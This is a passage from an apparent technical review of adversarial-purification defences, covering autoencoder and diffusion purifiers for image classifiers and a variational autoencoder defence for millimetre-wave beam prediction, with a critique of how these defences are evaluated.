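The masked autoencoder lost only 0.13 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, and 3.3 points under attack, when it was trained on 32×32 images of ten classes. Patches of a few pixels and the perturbations probably look much the same in both datasets. On clean images, the two purifiers trained on image pairs lost 3 to 4 points, and the diffusion purifiers lost nearly 11. DiffPure's figures have a margin of error of about 12 points, so its deficit is uncertain, particularly under attack.

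### When the attacker knows the purifier

Chen and Lu chose oblivious attacks, which they call the practical setting. These attacks make every purifier in their study look more robust than it would under white-box attacks. DiffPure scored 87.3% in their CIFAR-10 test, compared with 46.8% in white-box tests with the same classifier architecture. Their ranking of losses may also change under white-box attacks, because an oblivious attack cannot exploit any sensitivity that the purifier itself adds.

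Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO against an attacker who knows about the purifier and approximates its gradient. With a VGG-16 classifier, five copies of DISCO applied in sequence kept 57.8% accuracy under this attack, whereas a single copy kept 86.3% against AutoAttack run without knowledge of DISCO. Because DISCO is a differentiable network, an attacker could compute the exact gradient instead, which would probably lower accuracy further.

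The closest white-box counterpart to the comparison of losses comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*. They put a masked autoencoder in front of a large pretrained vision model and trained it with three different losses. Their own loss adds a contrastive term to clean reconstruction:

‖r(x) − x‖² + λ · max over allowed δ of C(e(x + δ), e(x))

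The contrastive loss C is low when the codes of an image and its attacked version point in nearly the same direction and the codes of other images point in different directions. Unlike TRADES on codes, C can't be lowered by shrinking the codes, which leaves their directions unchanged, or by giving every image the same code, which raises the loss. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255, computed through the whole system.

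| Loss for the autoencoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 91.56% | 1.19% |
| Clean reconstruction | 90.93% | 4.95% |
| Attacked reconstruction | 87.96% | 7.73% |
| Clean reconstruction and contrastive term | 79.31% | 40.31% |

Attacked reconstruction, the type of loss that gave DISCO 85% against oblivious attacks, added less than 7 points here. The contrastive term added 35 points to clean reconstruction but lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 points. The trade-off was much better on an easier task, telling aeroplanes from cars. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 lifted accuracy under attack from 34.7% to 80.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 96.7%.

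The robust accuracy figures are probably too high. Doubling the attack from 10 to 20 steps lowered the best CIFAR-10 result from 48.0% to 40.3%, so more steps might lower it further. AutoAttack should be a stronger test, but accuracy under it was 66.1%, which suggests that it was not working properly on this system.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also prove that low reconstruction error does not guarantee robustness. They construct a data distribution, an autoencoder and a classifier for which the reconstruction error is zero on clean inputs and very small on attacked ones, yet the classification loss under attack is large. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but the table suggests that real networks can behave similarly.

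### Adding a prediction loss fairly

The contrastive term comes close to a prediction loss without being one. It compares codes inside the autoencoder, and the training never consults the classifier. To measure what a prediction loss adds, an experiment could start from Chen and Lu's loss on both kinds of input and include one more term:

D(r(x′), x) + D(r(x), x) + c·L(F(r(x′)), y)

A controlled test would raise c from zero while keeping the network, training images, number of updates and frozen classifier F the same. The run with c = 0 is the baseline that most studies of prediction losses lack. A second series would train on new attacks generated against the whole system, again with and without the extra term, to separate the effect of better training attacks from the effect of the loss. Each run would need measurements of clean accuracy, white-box accuracy with exact gradients, PSNR against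 the clean original, and accuracy with a classifier not used in training. Several random seeds would be necessary because accuracy varied irregularly with the masking settings.

Two recent studies contain parts of this experiment. In one, *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) trained the guided denoiser's U-net on attacked images with added Gaussian noise. Their loss adds cross-entropy through a fixed classifier, weighted by 0.01, to a statistical distance between batches of denoised and clean images. Because this distance compares whole batches, no term compares a denoised image with its own clean original.

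Because denoisers often lower clean accuracy, Zhang and colleagues denoise a batch only if a statistical test flags it as suspicious, and they report that this step greatly improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the complete system reached 94.2% on clean images and 67.5% under a white-box attack at ε = 8/255. The test needs batches of about 100 images that are mostly clean or mostly attacked. When only a minority of the images in a batch were attacked, the test often classified the whole batch as clean, and overall accuracy fell to about 80%. Their ablations cover the detector, its threshold, the batch size and the added noise, but not the cross-entropy term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

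Dou and colleagues' masked autoencoder resisted white-box attacks better after fine-tuning with a classification loss. But the fine-tuning also introduced attacked training images and dropped the reconstruction term, so the gain combines the effects of three changes.

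## Joint training outside image recognition: millimetre-wave beam selection

AdvAE and JATP train a purifier but keep the classifier frozen. A defender can also train the classifier, so that it adapts to the purifier's output. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues did this for a network that chooses radio beams. Under their strongest oblivious attack, a denoising autoencoder raised the network's accuracy from 4.7% to 72.4%, and fine-tuning the two networks together raised it to 85.4%. They did not test an attack computed through both networks.

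### Choosing a beam from 13 measurements

Millimetre-wave radio offers high data rates, but its signals weaken quickly with distance and behind obstacles. A base station therefore concentrates its power in a narrow beam and must point it at the phone. In current 5G networks, the base station transmits on one beam after another, and the phone measures each one's strength and reports the strongest (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems*, 2025). Trying all 128 narrow beams in Khan and colleagues' 2026 system would take about 10 milliseconds.

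The system sends only 13 wider beams, which takes about 1 millisecond. The phone reports the 13 signal strengths, and a small neural network at the base station predicts which of the 128 narrow beams is best. This is an ordinary classification task. The data come from a simulation of downtown Boston, where a base station with 32 antennas serves phones across an area of 200 by 230 metres. The training set has 57,144 samples.

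The attacker changes the 13 reported strengths so that the network picks the wrong beam. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (2021) had already found that such attacks can greatly reduce the quality of beam selection. Khan and colleagues use the one-step ℓ2 attack and set its length ε from the perturbation-to-signal ratio, or PSR:

ε = √PSR · ‖x‖₂

At −20 decibels (dB), the magnitude of the perturbation is a tenth of that of the measurement vector. At −10 dB it is about a third, and at 0 dB the two are equal, so the strongest attack is not a small change.

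Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed this ratio. They liken a radio perturbation the receiver does not detect to an image change a person does not notice. They also proposed comparing the perturbation with the receiver's noise, and consider a perturbation nearly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise. Khan and colleagues report only the perturbation's ratio to the signal, so it is unclear which of their attacks a receiver could detect.

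### The variational autoencoder and its loss

An ordinary autoencoder maps each input to a single code. In a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the code. The decoder receives a random draw from that distribution:

z = μ + σ·n, with n drawn from a standard normal distribution

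The name comes from variational inference, a method that replaces a distribution too difficult to compute with the best match from a simpler family. The difficult distribution here is that of the codes that could have produced a given input, and the encoder's normal distribution q takes its place. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ standard normal)

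The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the penalty that the Lancaster method also used. For normal distributions it equals

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

summed over the entries of the code. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing. One with μ = 2 and σ = 1 costs 2, and one with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 costs 1.8, so the penalty discourages codes that are far from zero or very precise. When codes are imprecise, the decoder has to give similar outputs for neighbouring codes, which may help it ignore small perturbations.

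The bound holds for any distribution q, including one that the encoder computes from an attacked input. The encoder can therefore receive x′ while the decoder learns to output the clean x. With x̃ for an input that may be clean or attacked, Khan and colleagues' loss is

L_VAE = α·‖r(x̃) − x‖² + β·KL

The paper says that α should be much larger than β, but uses 0.9 and 0.5. The encoder narrows the 13 measurements through layers of 32 and 16 units to a code of 8 numbers, and the decoder reverses this. The autoencoder has about 2,400 parameters, compared with about 16,400 in the classifier.

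### Which weights change at each stage

Khan and colleagues start with a classifier trained on clean measurements. The defence then takes three stages:

1. They compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each input, and add the scaled gradient to the input. No weights change.
2. They train the autoencoder on every clean input and its attacked version, with the clean input as the target for both. Only the encoder and decoder change, and the loss doesn't involve the classifier.
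3. They fine-tune the system end to end on L_VAE + L(F(r(x̃)), y), the sum of the autoencoder loss and the cross-entropy loss. Both networks change.

Khan and colleagues describe the last stage both as fine-tuning the classifier and as training the entire pipeline. The second description fits the loss better, because the L_VAE term would be constant if only the classifier were trained.

Fine-tuning lets the classifier adapt to the autoencoder's errors. If the autoencoder shrinks every measurement by 10%, for example, the classifier can adjust its weights to the smaller values. This could make the autoencoder less likely to distort the measurements to suit the classifier. Khan and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error after fine-tuning, so the added loss's effect on fidelity is unknown.

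The disadvantage of joint training is that the two networks come to depend on each other. A classifier fine-tuned on recovered measurements may do worse on raw ones, and the fine-tuned autoencoder may work less well with other classifiers.

### Accuracy and running cost

The table gives the share of cases in which the network picked the best beam, which was 90.3% without an attack or a defence. The black-box attacks use the gradient of a substitute convolutional network. The last column gives the results for defensive distillation, which trains a second classifier on the softened probabilities of the first. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models* (2022) had proposed it for beam prediction.

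| Attack | PSR | No defence | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, fine-tuned with classifier | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | −20 dB | 79.5% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| Oblivious | −10 dB | 45.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| Oblivious | 0 dB | 4.7% | 72.4% | 85.4% | 45.3% |
| Black-box | −20 dB | 81.8% | 87.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Black-box | −10 dB | 47.8% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 72.6% |
| Black-box | 0 dB | 7.2% | 87.3% | 87.9% | 47.8% |

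Fine-tuning added 0.6 to 13.0 percentage points, about 5 on average. It helped most against the strongest oblivious attack, where the autoencoder alone left the most errors. At −20 dB, distillation did better than the autoencoder alone and came within 2 points of the fine-tuned system, but at 0 dB it was about 40 points behind that system.

Khan and colleagues state that the autoencoder preserves the network's performance on clean measurements, but their table doesn't include this result. The black-box results suggest a small loss. Accuracy with the autoencoder alone stayed between 87.3% and 87.5% at every attack strength tested, so the reconstruction itself probably causes the 3-point loss. If so, it would lower accuracy on clean measurements by about as much.

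The fine-tuned system scored 91.5% under the weakest black-box attack, more than the original classifier scored without any attack. The test set has over 10,000 samples, so the difference is too large to be sampling error. Fine-tuning must have improved the classifier for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as extra training. A fair comparison would include the original classifier after the same amount of extra training.

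The autoencoder adds 0.65 milliseconds to the classifier's 2.83 milliseconds per input, bringing prediction time to 3.48 milliseconds. Khan and colleagues compare methods by the time spent sending beams and treat prediction time as negligible, but prediction takes more than three times as long as sending 13 beams. Together, the two steps take about 4.5 milliseconds, still less than half the time needed to try all 128 beams.

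### Defense-VAE, the image defence behind the design

Li and Ji (2018) used the same combination of losses eight years earlier in *Defense-VAE*, training a variational autoencoder to turn attacked images into clean ones. They made 12 attacked versions of each training image, using the fast gradient sign method, a randomised variant of it and the Carlini–Wagner attack, each with four settings. Unlike Khan and colleagues, they did not also train the autoencoder on clean inputs.

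They tested three versions of the system. The first uses the original classifier, and the second retrains the classifier on the autoencoder's outputs. The third fine-tunes both networks on

L_VAE + λ·L(F(r(x′)), y)

which is Khan and colleagues' joint loss with an adjustable weight λ. The table gives average accuracy over several classifiers and the same three kinds of attack, all computed on the classifier alone. CelebA is a set of portraits, which the classifiers sorted into men and women.

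| Data | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Original classifier | Retrained classifier | Both fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

Retraining the classifier alone gave about three quarters of the total gain on Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, and a little under half on MNIST. Joint fine-tuning added another 0.6 to 1.8 points. Much of the gain that Khan and colleagues found may also come from retraining the classifier, but they did not test a retrained classifier behind an unchanged autoencoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned system again did better under attack than the original classifier on clean images.

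*MAD-VAE* (2020) adds a classification loss to Defense-VAE without fine-tuning the classifier. On MNIST, the added loss raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points, to about 99%, under the five attacks that fooled the undefended classifier.

Defense-VAE depended heavily on training with similar attacks. When Li and Ji left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of the Fashion-MNIST training set, accuracy under that attack fell from 74–87% to 31–44%, depending on the classifier. Adding a related attack, DeepFool, to the training set recovered most of the lost accuracy. Khan and colleagues used the same one-step attack in training and testing, changing only the network that supplied the gradient in the black-box tests, so their results do not show how the autoencoder would handle a different kind of attack.

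The main advantage of Li and Ji's autoencoder over Defense-GAN was speed. Because it doesn't need to run a search for each image, it cleaned 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442 seconds. That makes the design attractive for a base station, which has only milliseconds to choose a beam.

### The missing white-box test

Khan and colleagues never test a white-box attack on the full defended system. The "white-box" results in their table are for attacks on the classifier alone. The black-box attacks don't account for the autoencoder either, because the substitute network is trained on clean measurements rather than on the defended system's outputs.

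A white-box attack would be easy to run because the autoencoder is a small differentiable network and an attacker could average the gradient over several random codes. Khan and colleagues criticise earlier autoencoder defences for relying on fast gradient methods, which they say produce crude perturbations that often fail, but their own attack is also a single gradient step. Hoang and colleagues consider a purifier effective only if it withstands both strong attacks designed for it and attackers who know its random numbers.

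The closest test on radio data is in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024), where the task was to identify how a radio signal encodes its data. They re-tested a defence that combines an adversarially trained classifier with an autoencoder that rejects inputs it reconstructs badly. Their attack raises the classification loss until the classifier is wrong, then lowers the reconstruction error until the autoencoder accepts the signal. Against this attack, the defence's accuracy was 10%, counting rejected attacks as correct. The result does not transfer directly to Khan and colleagues' system, because this autoencoder detects attacks instead of removing them, but it shows that attackers can fool a classifier and an autoencoder at once.

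Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, argue that attackers will rarely know every processing step inside a base station, but acknowledge that defences of this kind have failed in computer vision. An operator may also be unable to keep those steps secret, for instance if many base stations run the same published software.

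### Judging a recovered measurement

The attack, the denoiser and the joint loss carry over from images with few changes, but judging the recovered input is harder than with images. A person can see that a purifier has blurred a photograph or turned a 3 into an 8, whereas nobody can tell by looking at 13 signal strengths whether they are right. Scores such as SSIM, which were designed for images, do not help either.

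Khan and colleagues report a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.1% at −10 dB, but don't say what the percentage is relative to. They also show that the recovered signal strengths have nearly the same overall distribution as the clean ones. This is weak evidence of recovery, since shuffling the measurements among phones would make the beam predictions useless without changing the distribution. The main test is therefore whether the network still picks the right beam.

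Accuracy is also the only guide when an operator decides how strongly to denoise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a purifier for modulation classification on clean signals mixed with Gaussian noise:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·noise

The purifier's training loss is E‖(r(x_t, t) − x)/(1 − t)‖², a squared reconstruction error weighted more heavily when the input is nearly clean. The loss has no prediction term, and the classifier stays unchanged. At test time, the operator chooses a start time t based on how clean they assume the signal is. A lower t means stronger denoising.

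| Start time | Clean | Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.1 | DeepFool, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 71.5% |

No setting was best in every column. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85, which lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points compared with 0.90 but raises accuracy under projected gradient descent by 4 points. Retraining the classifier on denoised signals might recover some of the clean accuracy, as it did for attacked images with Defense-VAE, but they did not try this. Training the purifier took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 14.7 for adversarial training of the classifier.

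A neighbouring beam may work almost as well as the best one, so accuracy does not fully measure the effect of a wrong choice. The base station can also try its top few predictions. Under the strongest oblivious attack, the best beam was among the fine-tuned system's top three predictions 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the undefended network without an attack. Khan and colleagues measured signal quality and data rate for beam selection without attacks, but only accuracy for the defended system under attack, so their results do not show how much speed a phone would lose in an attack.
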